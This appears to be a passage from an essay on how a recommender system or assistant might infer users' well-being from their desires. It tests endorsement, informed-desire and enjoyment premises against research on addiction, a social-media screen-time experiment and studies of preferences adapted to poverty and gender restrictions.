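| Activity | Self-reported wanting | Pleasantness during the activity |
|---|---|---|
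| Watching a video feed | 78 | 34 |
| Calling a friend | 58 | 71 |
| Practising the piano | 33 | 46 |

Before relying on the new column, the researcher should check that it doesn't simply measure wanting again. She can do this by making the phone buzz with a notification midway through some of the videos. If the buzz raises the user's desire to keep watching by 15 points and her pleasantness rating for the current video by 14, both answers probably reflect the same urge. If her desire rises by 15 and the pleasantness rating doesn't change, the researcher can then check that the rating does respond to enjoyment by making the sound crackle, which should lower it at once. If the question passes both tests, there is some reason to trust the 34, and on the enjoyment premise the system should then favour the call.

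## Checking the premises against addiction

Someone addicted to a drug may want it intensely while hating the craving, knowing the damage and expecting little pleasure from the next dose. The drug would probably rank first in a scan, a record of choices and a rating of wanting. The baseline premise counts any actual desire, so it implies that a system serving this person should help them get the drug. Few people would accept that, so addiction is a good test of whether the other three premises do better. What they imply depends partly on what kind of desire a craving is, and researchers disagree about that.

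### Sensitization, withdrawal and habit

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction. They argued that when vulnerable people take a drug repeatedly, with gaps between doses, their dopamine system becomes more reactive to the drug and its cues. The change can last for years after the last dose. Since dopamine produces wanting and not liking, as the experiments with rats and sugar water suggested, these people want the drug more and more, whether or not they enjoy it more.

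The sensitized system reacts to cues in bursts rather than being overactive all the time, and the reaction depends on where the person is. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to want a cigarette as landing approaches. Readings from the neural channel may therefore be misleading, because people are scanned in a place where they don't take cocaine. Robinson and Berridge think such differences in setting partly explain why some studies of people with addictions find an exaggerated dopamine response and others a weakened one.

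Some striking human evidence comes from side effects of drugs for Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients crave their dopamine medication and visit several neurologists to get more of it, but they don't necessarily like it more than patients who don't crave it.

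An older account holds that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. Opponent-process theory, the formal version of this account, says that the brain counters the drug's pleasant effect with an unpleasant one. The unpleasant effect grows with repeated use, so the drug gives less pleasure and withdrawal feels worse. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal. But if that were the main cause of addiction, relieving the distress should end it, and people often relapse months after detoxification. People also become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal.

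On a third account, addiction is a habit that cues trigger automatically. Robinson and Berridge quote a psychologist who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that the psychologist was smoking. Habits like this take over when attention wanders, so they don't explain why someone would struggle against an urge and lose. They also fit badly with the ingenuity many people need to raise money, find a seller and agree a price. Some habit theorists reply that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. But if that quality is an intense desire to take the drug, the desire explains the addiction and the habit adds little to the explanation.

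Robinson and Berridge are judging their own theory against its rivals, and they accept that withdrawal, social pressure and poor self-control all contribute to drug use. Each account could be right about different people, or about one person at different times of day. The accounts matter here because they describe different shared causes. A drink that stops withdrawal makes the drinker feel better than they otherwise would. A drink taken out of pure habit may involve hardly any desire to assess. If sensitization is responsible, the desire is real and strong, but its strength is a poor guide to how much pleasure or relief the drink will bring.

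### Cocaine users who chose a dose they called worthless

In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could earn infusions by pressing either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered saline and the other delivered a dose of cocaine too low for the users to notice any pleasure or arousal, or for the researchers to detect any cardiovascular change. The users said that both buttons were worthless and gave only saline, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Fischman, who reported the study, recalled that they often insisted they had been sampling the two equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

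In both studies, people's behaviour showed a pull that they did not report. A low rating of wanting is therefore weak evidence that someone feels no pull toward something, at least when their choices suggest otherwise.

The result also makes two of the bridging premises, endorsement and informed desire, harder to apply. People can't approve or disapprove of a desire they don't know they have, so a researcher testing endorsement would first have to show the users the record of their button presses. The users would also need that record, among other facts, to make an informed choice. The enjoyment premise is easier to apply, since the users reported no pleasure. Even if the cocaine gave them pleasure too faint to notice, which could explain the presses, that would be a poor reason to supply it.

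### Liking does not have to fall

Robinson and Berridge claim only that in addiction, wanting the drug grows relative to liking it, which can happen even if liking stays the same. People often take the theory to mean that liking must also decline. Robinson and Berridge wrote in 1993 that there was very little objective evidence of declining pleasure, and they still think so. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their original paper showed liking in moderate decline. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who believed that people raise their doses because the pleasure is fading. But people may also raise their doses because they have become tolerant to a drug's unpleasant or disabling effects.

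A ten-year study they cite followed drinkers, some of whom developed alcohol use disorder. Those who did reported wanting alcohol more as the years passed, while their liking for it "remained high and stable".

A survey by File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, found a similar pattern across four kinds of substance and ten activities, including gambling and social media. The 749 participants, recruited online in Hungary, imagined being about to do things they said they had overdone in the past year, and rated how good they would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. People with heavier and more severe use expected to need more willpower but didn't expect to feel any better or worse.

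This is weaker evidence than the ten-year study, because File and colleagues surveyed people only once and asked about imagined situations. Willpower is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since someone who longs for a drink and sees no reason to refuse it may never have had to think about willpower.

Still, a designer can't assume that a person with an addiction has stopped enjoying the drug. Some people will have stopped, and the enjoyment premise gives no reason to supply them with it. If a person still enjoys the drug, any case against it has to rest on something other than the enjoyment premise.

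### Five people and what each premise implies

Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compares two addicts with the same physical condition. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it but always gives in. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions, so he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt later adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition.

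A fourth person represents the drinkers in the ten-year study. He wants alcohol much more than he used to and still enjoys it just as much.

The fifth comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*. Parfit imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire becomes very painful if you go without for an hour, but you have a lifetime's supply, so you never have to. You only mildly regret being addicted.

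The table shows whether each premise supports helping the person get the drug. It covers only what would serve that person, and a developer may have other reasons to refuse, such as the law.

| Person | Endorsement | Informed desire | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | No | Depends on whether vivid knowledge weakens the craving or feeds it | Depends on how pleasant the drug is and what it costs later |
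| Willing addict | Yes | As above | As above |
| Wanton addict | No answer | As above | As above |
| Drinker who still enjoys it | Depends on whether he approves | As above | Yes, unless later costs outweigh the pleasure |
| Parfit's injected addict | Not to create the craving; yes to today's dose | Not to create the craving; yes to today's dose | No gain from creating the craving; yes to today's dose |

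**Endorsement.** The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. A system that promotes what he endorses should therefore help him refrain, even though a record of his choices would show him taking the drug every time.

Compulsion is less absolute in real cases than in Frankfurt's. Robinson and Berridge describe addiction as a compulsion that people can often resist but still eventually give in to. Suppose someone has five strong urges a day and a 99% chance of resisting each. If the urges are independent, the chance of getting through 30 days without a lapse is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. A lapse is therefore very weak evidence that a person has changed their mind about quitting.

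On the endorsement premise, the willing addict should get the drug. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks this man takes the drug freely but lacks free will, because he would crave it whatever he thought of the craving. Scanlon describes the match between his craving and his approval as a coincidence, but that alone doesn't discredit the approval. People get hungry whether or not they approve of hunger, and this doesn't discredit their approval of eating. Evidence that the drug itself produces the approval would be a better reason for doubt. A researcher could ask him again after several weeks without the drug. If he approves only while he is using it, his attitude isn't settled.

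The premise relies on an attitude that the wanton doesn't have. Frankfurt distinguishes him from a neutral person, who has considered both desires and finds them equally acceptable. The two are hard to tell apart, because a wanton who is asked what he would want himself to choose may well make up an answer, though answers that change from week to week would be a clue. Frankfurt adds that adults can be more or less wanton, and wantonness is probably common with minor habits. Plenty of people must have opened a feed thousands of times without ever considering whether they want to be drawn to it.

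The informed-desire premise needs only first-order desires, so it can be applied to the wanton. But Brandt's method relies on imagining the facts vividly, and Robinson and Berridge report that vividly imagining drug use can itself trigger craving. Picturing a hospital ward might weaken the desire for the drug and picturing the high might strengthen it, though both belong in an accurate account of the drug.

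One check is to record what the person expects from the drug before and after such a session. If his desire rises from 60 to 85 out of 100 but he expects the same pleasure and harm as before, he has learned nothing new about the drug, so the imagery has probably acted as a cue. If his desire falls because he now expects less pleasure or more harm, information is the better explanation. The researcher should then ask him again a few days later, in a place he doesn't associate with using the drug.

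An addict's craving may also survive everything he learns. Incentive-sensitization theory gives a reason to expect this, because it holds that a sensitized person can want a drug without expecting to like it much. Brandt's test would then count the craving as rational, like any other ingrained desire. Railton's version does better, because an informed adviser may know all about the craving without sharing it.

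**Enjoyment.** The drinker is the hardest case for this premise. Suppose alcohol raises his pleasure from 3 to 6 for three hours in the evening, a gain of 9. Poor sleep then lowers it from 3 to 2 for eight hours the next day, a loss of 8, which leaves a net gain of 1. If he also spends an hour arguing with his wife, at −1 instead of 3, he loses another 4 and ends up with a net loss of 3.

Counting later harms gives a sensible answer for many drinkers, but it makes the case against drinking depend on those harms. If a drinker has an unusually robust body and a forgiving wife, a hedonist should conclude that the drinking is good for him, even if he is ashamed of it.

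**The injected addict.** All three premises agree that nobody should give you the addiction but that, if someone has, you should have this morning's injection. You would rather not be addicted, and more information wouldn't change that, since you already know everything about the drug. Creating the addiction would also bring you no pleasure. But once you have the craving, missing an injection would be very painful. You would therefore want yourself to take it this morning, you would still want it if fully informed, and taking it would spare you pain. A system designed only to satisfy strong desires would wrongly favor giving you the addiction.

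### Desires about one's life as a whole

Parfit devised the addiction case as an objection to theories that add up the satisfaction of all a person's desires. Suppose your desire for an injection of the drug has a strength of 90 each morning, and your wish not to be addicted has a strength of 30. Satisfying the first and frustrating the second gives a net gain of 60 a day. By this count, the injections improve your life by 21,900 units a year, even though they only give you a daily chore.

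An obvious repair is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that agony isn't bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony intensely desires not to be in that state, but would much prefer not to have that desire, since without it they wouldn't be in pain, so the repaired theory would ignore it.

This objection would also defeat a careless version of the endorsement premise. Frankfurt's version instead concerns whether the person wants to be moved by the desire. People in agony generally want their desire for relief to move them, for instance to call a doctor. Researchers should therefore ask "Given that you have this desire, do you want to act on it?" rather than "Would you rather not have this desire?"

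Parfit's own solution is to count only global desires, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Globally, you prefer not to be addicted. The morning desires don't count separately, because you already took them into account when forming that preference.

Global preferences can change with the life a person leads. The willing addict might be glad to be addicted but would also have been glad to be sober if he had never started. Parfit discusses a similar problem, in which you choose how to spend an evening and would be glad afterwards whichever you chose. He suggests comparing how glad you would be. If the addict would be mildly glad of his life and his sober counterpart very glad of his, the sober life is better. Only one of those lives will happen, so a researcher would have to estimate how glad he would have been of the other, perhaps from people who have recovered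 from addiction.

Heathwood (2019) raises a further objection in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five strangers. You prefer, all things considered, the life that ends there, so a theory that counts only global preferences seems to imply that dying was best for *you*. But dying, though admirable, was surely a sacrifice. Heathwood concludes that desire theorists face the objection from Parfit's addict if they add up all desires, and the trolley objection if they appeal only to global ones.

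Global desires are also too coarse for many everyday decisions. A user's desire not to be "someone who is always on my phone" is useful for an assistant to know, but it doesn't settle whether to show them the feed at nine o'clock on Thursday.

### Attraction and mere disposition

Heathwood's own solution is to distinguish two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anything they do voluntarily is something they wanted to do. In the genuine-attraction sense, they want something only if it appeals to them and they feel some enthusiasm for it. If a man gives up a walk in the country to sit with a miserable acquaintance, he wants the visit in the behavioural sense, but only the walk attracts him. Heathwood proposes that only genuine attraction counts toward a person's good.

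A bare disposition may be worth little. In his best-known example, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he can't see that the state gives him any reason to turn them on. If Parfit's addict is in a similar state about injections, satisfying that disposition each morning does him no good.

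If the drug does appeal to the addict, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it. This is less implausible than it sounds, because Parfit's example leaves out nearly everything that makes addiction bad. The dose never needs to rise, the supply never runs out and nobody loses a job. Heathwood compares giving someone this addiction to introducing them to a new food or hobby that they come to love. But his view still conflicts with the endorsement premise, which gives decisive weight to the addict's wish to be rid of the craving.

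The repair also gives a plausible account of quitting. A smoker who resists cigarettes for a month does what he most wants, in the behavioural sense, at every moment, yet he would call the month dreadful. On Heathwood's view he is right, because he was attracted to the cigarettes he didn't smoke. The benefit of quitting comes later, so if he died of something unrelated on the last day of the month, quitting would have made his life worse.

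Sensitized wanting is harder to place. The cocaine users who pressed a button they called worthless look much like Quinn's radio-switcher. Most cravings, though, feel urgent and fix a person's attention on the drug, which seems closer to attraction. Heathwood offers a possible test. If you are genuinely attracted to something and believe you have it, you take pleasure in it. Someone who craves a drug, takes it and feels no pleasure would then lack genuine attraction, at least by the time he has it.

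That seems the right answer, but it brings the repaired desire theory close to the enjoyment premise. The two still differ when a person is pleased about something that isn't an experience, such as a child's exam results. They will usually agree about drugs and feeds, and ratings of pleasantness would be good evidence for both. Heathwood admits that genuine attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire, since people's choices don't always follow it.

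### An experiment on social media

The feed is a much milder case than cocaine, but researchers have measured it more directly. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used a phone app to record the screen time of about 2,000 American adults. The experiment ran for several months in 2020 and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they let a random 60% set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately.

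People who received the payments used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 39%. They still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is habit-forming. Access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, even though people weren't paid to set them. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

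These and the study's other measures bear on different premises.

| Measure | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal phone use, judged looking back | Both payments and limits brought actual use closer to the ideal | Endorsement |
| Self-set limits | 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end | Endorsement, through demand for commitment |
| Predictions of future use | People without payments or limits guessed about 6 minutes a day too low | Informed desire, since they had a relevant fact slightly wrong |
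| Use after the payments ended | 19, then 12 fewer minutes a day | Habit, and perhaps informed desire if people had learned what using less was like |
| Well-being over the past three weeks | A small improvement with payments | Enjoyment, but only indirectly |

The evidence about endorsement is the strongest, because people's stated ideal use agrees with limits that had real consequences for them. One weakness is that the survey asked people what limits they would like and encouraged them to set those limits a moment later. Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

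There is little evidence about enjoyment. Nobody asked participants how pleasant the apps were during use, and the well-being questions covered sleep and concentration as well as happiness. People could have enjoyed the apps the whole time but lost sleep because of them, or been bored throughout, and either would fit the results.

### What the 31% figure assumes

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, and the other 26 minutes are estimated with an economic model.

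In the model, a person planning ahead values an amount of use x at u(x). When the time comes, they choose as if it were worth u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. Use also builds up a stock of habit,

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ),

where ρ, which is less than 1, determines how much of the habit carries over to the next period. A larger stock makes further use more attractive, so giving in today increases the demand for use tomorrow. The 22 and 48 minutes fit a simple picture in which every extra minute eventually produces about 0.54 of a further minute, because 22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) is about 48. The full model is more complicated, and its estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade.

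The estimate also rests on a normative assumption. The model treats the plan as what the person really wants and temptation as a distortion, so any use beyond the plan counts as a self-control problem. This bridging premise is close to endorsement but not identical to it, since a person can abandon a plan and be glad of it, as Ferreira's Norah might be about the Snickers. The looking-back question partly addresses this difference, because people whose use fell also reported being closer to their ideal. Still, someone who judged the feed only by enjoyment could accept every measurement in the study and reject the 31% estimate.

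### A later review by the same team

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to the experiment in a June policy brief, *Digital addiction*, and put the share of people who set binding limits at 89%. The earlier figure of 78% included only those who also kept using the limits through the final weeks.

The brief highlights how much people differ. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. A system that gave everyone the average treatment would bother many people who are content with their use and do too little for those who most want help.

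The payments raised the overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of this gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The reductions had lasted at most six weeks when the researchers measured their effects, so larger benefits or costs might have appeared later.

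People can overuse something and still get a lot out of it. The brief estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while other estimates put the value of a single platform to its users at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. These figures are rough and measure what people would pay, not how much pleasure they get, but they suggest that the endorsement premise would rarely support removing the feed altogether. The average participant used the apps for about 155 minutes a day, and the premise would support keeping roughly 107 of those minutes.

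The experiment predates much of the growth in short-form video, and its participants were adults who chose to take part, so today's figures could be quite different. Adjusting the sample to resemble the American population increases the estimated effect of self-control problems.

The brief's most useful idea for a designer is the distinction between addictive and engaging features, both of which increase the time people spend on an app. People choosing in advance would rather not have an addictive feature, but would want to allow themselves more time on the app if it had an engaging one. The distinction also matters legally, since a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing their platforms.

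A company could test for the difference by asking users each evening which features they want the next day. Suppose autoplay and a better search tool each add 15 minutes to daily use. If 70% of users switch autoplay off in advance and only 5% switch off the search tool, that suggests most users want the search tool but not autoplay, yet a system that counted only time spent would treat the two as equal.

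## Checking the premises against preferences adapted to hardship

When asked, many people in the screen-time experiment said they wanted to use their phones less. A person who has always had few choices may have no such complaint. She may want the life she has, approve of wanting it and enjoy it, while a visitor might think she has settled for very little.

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to restricted options. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster takes the standard example from Aesop. A fox wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as rejecting a preference because one cannot fulfil it. In Elster's account, the change happens without the fox noticing. If the fox had deliberately learned to like lower-growing fruit, Elster would have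 called that character planning and found nothing wrong with it.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar worry about poverty, writing of beggars, dominated housewives and people long out of work who learn to take pleasure in "small mercies". Begon points out in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that these people are not obviously fooling themselves as the fox does, since many know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it.

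Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, discusses village women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy, and they weren't angry about either. After a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions, they began asking local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A survey of their satisfaction before the programme would have given officials little reason to act.

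### When all the measurements agree

Suppose a woman left school at twelve and married at eighteen. She keeps house for her husband's family, and he decides how they spend their money. The assistant on her phone could help her run the household or tell her about a free bookkeeping course in the next town. Here are invented scores for her and for an unwilling addict.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | The addict and his drug | The woman and keeping house |
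|---|---|---|
| Wanting | 90 | 80 |
| Approval of being moved by the desire | 5 | 85 |
| Pleasantness during the activity | 30 | 70 |

A researcher can tell from the addict's conflicting scores that something is wrong. The woman's scores agree, but her restricted options could have produced all of them. If no woman she knows handles money, she has had little occasion to want to. She has probably heard people criticise women who do. She has also put her effort into the house, so she takes pride and pleasure in it.

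That makes her approval weak evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that keeping house is better for her than paid work would be. If it is better, there is a 90% chance that she would approve of it. If it isn't, there is still an 85% chance, because she would have adapted to it. Learning that she approves then raises the probability that keeping house is better for her from 50% to only 51%. This doesn't show that her life is bad.

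### Endorsing a subordinate role

Elster thought that adaptation undermines people's autonomy, their ability to decide for themselves. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees and tries to explain why. On this account, the fox's preference results from a covert influence, a cause that could not move a person in the same way if they knew about it. Once the fox realises that he dislikes the grapes only because they are out of reach, he can no longer tell himself that he dislikes them for being sour.

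Begon gives a more realistic example of a woman who believes she lost interest in becoming a scientist, when in fact a sexist teacher kept undermining her. She rejects his view that women are unsuited to science, so when she recognises his influence, she has to find another reason for her choice or reconsider it. If she had given up science because she had little talent for it, she could learn this and remain happy in her career. Colburn's account therefore does not condemn every preference that people form without noticing, as Nussbaum complained that Elster's did.

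It also suggests a test. The researcher tells the person what may have caused a preference and then asks whether they still hold it.

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Bruckner presumes that adaptive preferences are rational and uses the person's own appraisal to identify exceptions. For example, a runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming and be glad of the change, so the presumption holds. A man who winces whenever he says he never wanted children has also adapted, but he does not stand by the result, so his preference would be an exception.

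This is the endorsement premise applied to adaptation. It works well for those two men, but the woman who keeps house is a harder case. Suppose she leaves money to her husband because her mother taught her that women should. When the researcher points this out, she answers that her mother was right. Begon discusses a woman like this, who has absorbed a complete set of sexist norms. When she examines any one of them, she judges it by the others and finds it acceptable. She meets Bruckner's condition, and Colburn's test finds no covert influence.

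A defender of endorsement can accept this result. Nuns take vows of obedience, and most of us would hesitate to tell a contented nun that she is mistaken about her own good. But a nun who entered her order at thirty has usually seen other ways to live. The woman has only ever had one set of standards to judge her life by, so her approval doesn't show what she would think of it if she knew others.

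The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes suggests checking whether the preference conflicts with the rest of the person's life, including what makes them anxious or afraid. Begon objects that women who have absorbed milder forms of sexism may feel no such conflict, and that people often feel stress about things they are right to want. The check is still worth making because it takes little effort. The woman's fear of her husband would be a strong reason to doubt her answers, though its absence would be only a weak reason to trust them.

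Begon's own solution is to ask what the preference is supposed to be evidence of. A *well-being adaptive preference* is a poor guide to the person's interests, because it results from influences they would not accept as reasons. A *justice adaptive preference* is a poor guide to what society owes them. The woman's preference may be a good guide to her interests, given what she now values, without showing whether she has had a fair chance at anything else. Her assistant could reasonably help her run the household, but a council would be making a serious mistake if it used records from thousands of such assistants to decide that local women didn't need a bookkeeping course.

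### Preferring what was never on offer

The informed-desire premise requires the woman to have facts about the alternative, such as what bookkeepers earn, who looks after their children and how other husbands reacted. More facts about housekeeping won't help, since she already knows far more about it than the researcher does.

Nussbaum thinks that adaptation refutes the view that a person's good consists in satisfying her preferences, even informed ones. If deprived women prefer what they have, the view seems to imply that they are doing well and that nothing needs to change.

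Baber (2017) replies in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that this argument confuses preferring something with desiring it. Preferring one thing to another means ranking it higher, which doesn't require longing for it. A woman who walks two miles for water may never think about taps, but she would take one at once if someone offered it. She therefore prefers having a tap, so a preference theory counts her as worse off without one and gives a reason to lay the pipes.

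Her daily choices can't reveal this preference, because choices only rank the available options. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose book on adaptation is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, warns against taking people's choices for their considered preferences when they are making the best of a bad situation. Begon describes a disabled person who sensibly decides against university because the available ones exclude or mistreat disabled students. A system that learned only from choices would infer that this person doesn't want a degree, even though they might gladly attend an accessible university.

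Baber's reply fits Nussbaum's villagers well, since they asked for clean water once they saw their situation differently. Baber adds that when people do come to like conditions that others think bad, they are usually better off getting what they like, and that they are harmed by the lack of anything they would rank higher.

The reply works less well for someone who would turn down the better option. Begon imagines a disabled person who has come to believe that university is not for people like them. That person may rank staying at home above even a fully accessible university. A preference theorist can predict that better information would change the ranking, but facts alone may not be enough. In Begon's summary, the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo requires people to reflect on "live" alternatives, which are ones they can reasonably see themselves taking. The woman might come to think she could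 do the bookkeeping course after a morning in class beside someone from her own street, whereas from a leaflet she would learn only that the course exists.

Longer experience would inform her better, but it might also change what she values. Full-information theories face this difficulty with any choice that transforms the chooser.

### Getting used to less

When hardship lasts, people may regain some of the pleasure they lost, or they may start to use the rating scale differently. A woman who rates her afternoon at 70 could mean that it was as pleasant as an afternoon anyone else rates at 70, or that it was good by the standards of her own life.

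To tell these apart, a researcher could ask her to rate a few experiences that everyone can have in the same way, such as tasting a spoonful of sugar water and holding one hand in cold water for a minute. If her ratings match those of people with easier lives, her 70 is probably comparable with theirs. The check is only partial because someone can rate simple sensations as others do and still have low standards for what counts as a good day.

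Suppose her pleasure really has recovered. *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators* (Crettaz and Suter, 2013) describes a theory on which each person's well-being has a fairly stable baseline, to which it returns after a lottery win or the loss of a job. If moment-to-moment pleasure worked like this, the enjoyment premise would imply that a hard life is about as good as an easy one once a person is used to either. A hedonist can say that a hardship people no longer feel has stopped being bad for them. That is easier to believe about an old car than about dirty water, which keeps making people ill even after they get used to it.

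Even if the 70 is accurate, it measures only how much she enjoys her present life. The enjoyment premise favours whatever would give her the most pleasure, and nobody knows how much she would enjoy bookkeeping. She has nothing to compare her present life with, unlike addicts, who can make some comparison because they have usually spent part of their lives without the drug.

### Five years of poverty in Switzerland

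Crettaz and Suter looked for signs of adaptation in a yearly survey of the same Swiss households. They counted how many years between 2006 and 2010 each household spent below the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income after tax, adjusted for household size. About 77% of people were never poor in that time, and 1.8% were poor in all five years.

They then compared the answers of about 1,300 people in 2010, adjusting for current income, education, employment, age, sex and household size. People who had spent more years in poverty gave more cheerful answers to several questions. If people don't adapt, extra years of poverty should make their answers gloomier or leave them unchanged.

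| Indicator | Change with each extra year in poverty | Change with five years |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of blaming missing items on lack of money | −12.8% | −50% |
| Odds of being unable to afford three or more of nine items | −14.6% | −55% |
| Odds of being more satisfied with household income | +9.3% | +56% |
| Odds of being more satisfied with one's own finances | +7.7% | +45% |
| Odds of having more difficulty making ends meet | −10% | −41% |
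| Income the person says they need to get by | −5.4% | −24% |
| Odds of lacking more items, whatever the reason | −0.6% | −3% |
| Deprivation index weighted by public opinion, from 0 to 100 | +0.18 points | +0.9 points |
| Odds of being more satisfied with life in general | No significant change | No significant change |

Someone who had been poor for five years would be more likely to say they did without things by choice than someone who had never been poor, even if both lacked the same number of items and were alike in every other way the researchers measured. If the person who had never been poor had a 50% chance of giving money as the reason, the other would have about a 34% chance.

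The plain count of missing items hardly changed, because it doesn't depend on why people lack them. The weighted index was also stable. It counts the items people say they can't afford and gives more weight to those that more of the population considers necessary. When the researchers removed the weights, the sign of adaptation returned. They suggest that people find it harder to get used to lacking something that nearly everyone considers essential.

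Crettaz and Suter also count general life satisfaction as robust, probably because it depends on health and many other things besides money. That makes it less useful for detecting poverty. By their estimates, doubling someone's income multiplies the odds of greater satisfaction with household income by about 3.7, but the odds of greater satisfaction with life by only about 1.4.

Something other than adaptation could explain the changes. Among people with the same low income in 2010, those who had spent few years in poverty had often become poor recently. They may still have had the rent and car payments of a richer household, so they would have found it harder to make ends meet even if nobody adapted. The researchers also didn't adjust for savings, which would let some households live fairly comfortably on a low income for years. And they included only Swiss citizens born in Switzerland,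 whose poverty is far milder than that of Nussbaum's villagers.

The pattern still suggests that an assistant asking about someone's holidays should record separately whether they take holidays and whether they say they want them. "I'm not really a holiday person" may be true, but it is weaker evidence of what someone wants if they haven't been able to afford a holiday for five years.

### Where a preference came from

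A researcher who suspects adaptation needs to know the history of the preference. Suppose the woman talked about becoming a teacher until she was twelve, the year she left school. The timing suggests that she gave up the ambition because she had lost the chance. If she had begged to leave school while her sisters stayed on, adaptation would be less likely. People tend to remember their past wishes as closer to their present ones than they were, so the researcher should also ask her sisters and, if possible, find an old school report.

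Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if these preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. A judge's daughter might have had every opportunity, joined a strict religious community at thirty and now defer to her husband about money. If deferring is bad for the woman who left school at twelve, it seems bad for the judge's daughter too, although she didn't adapt to anything. The runner who took up swimming did adapt, and wasn't harmed by it.

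*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) responds that some adaptation involves a specific error in reasoning. Suppose someone with a long commute values fuel efficiency above a smart interior when choosing a car. The efficient model then sells out, and they decide that efficiency never mattered much. Their commute is as long as before, so they have no reason to care less about fuel. They could have bought the other car and admitted that it was their second choice.

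Dorsey's argument concerns what makes a preference bad, but a preference's history can also matter as evidence. If the woman would have come to approve of almost any role her family gave her, her approval is weak evidence that this one is good for her, even if it happens to suit her. A designer who treats endorsement as a sign of a person's good therefore has a reason to investigate how the endorsement came about. If the designer instead thinks a person's good consists of endorsement, the history matters only if learning about it would change the person's mind.

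### Offering more options

Begon reports that Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it would disappear under better conditions or with better information. Researchers can test this by improving the conditions and seeing whether the preference disappears.

The economist Robert Jensen did so in an experiment published in 2012. For three years, recruiters visited randomly chosen villages in rural India and helped young women get jobs in outsourcing, such as call-centre work. The industry was so new that hardly anyone in the villages had heard of these jobs. Women aged 15 to 21 in those villages were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely than women in the comparison villages to marry or have a child in that time. More of them took paid work or continued their education. They also said they wanted fewer children and hoped to work more steadily throughout their lives.

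The recruiters therefore changed both what the women did and what they said they wanted. For at least a small share of them, early marriage had depended on the lack of another option. The experiment can't show how many of the others wanted to marry early, since some may have wanted to work but had parents who refused, and some may not have qualified for the jobs.

Another Indian study suggests that people also respond to what they see others doing. A law passed in 1993 reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues analysed 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. People generally had higher aspirations for boys than for girls. In villages that were assigned a female leader for two election cycles, this gap was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents than in villages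 where the post had never been reserved. The gap between boys and girls in educational attainment also disappeared in the villages with two cycles of female leadership.

The researchers found no evidence that young women's job opportunities had improved. Seeing a woman run the council was apparently enough to raise what girls and their parents hoped for, which fits Terlazzo's requirement that alternatives be live.

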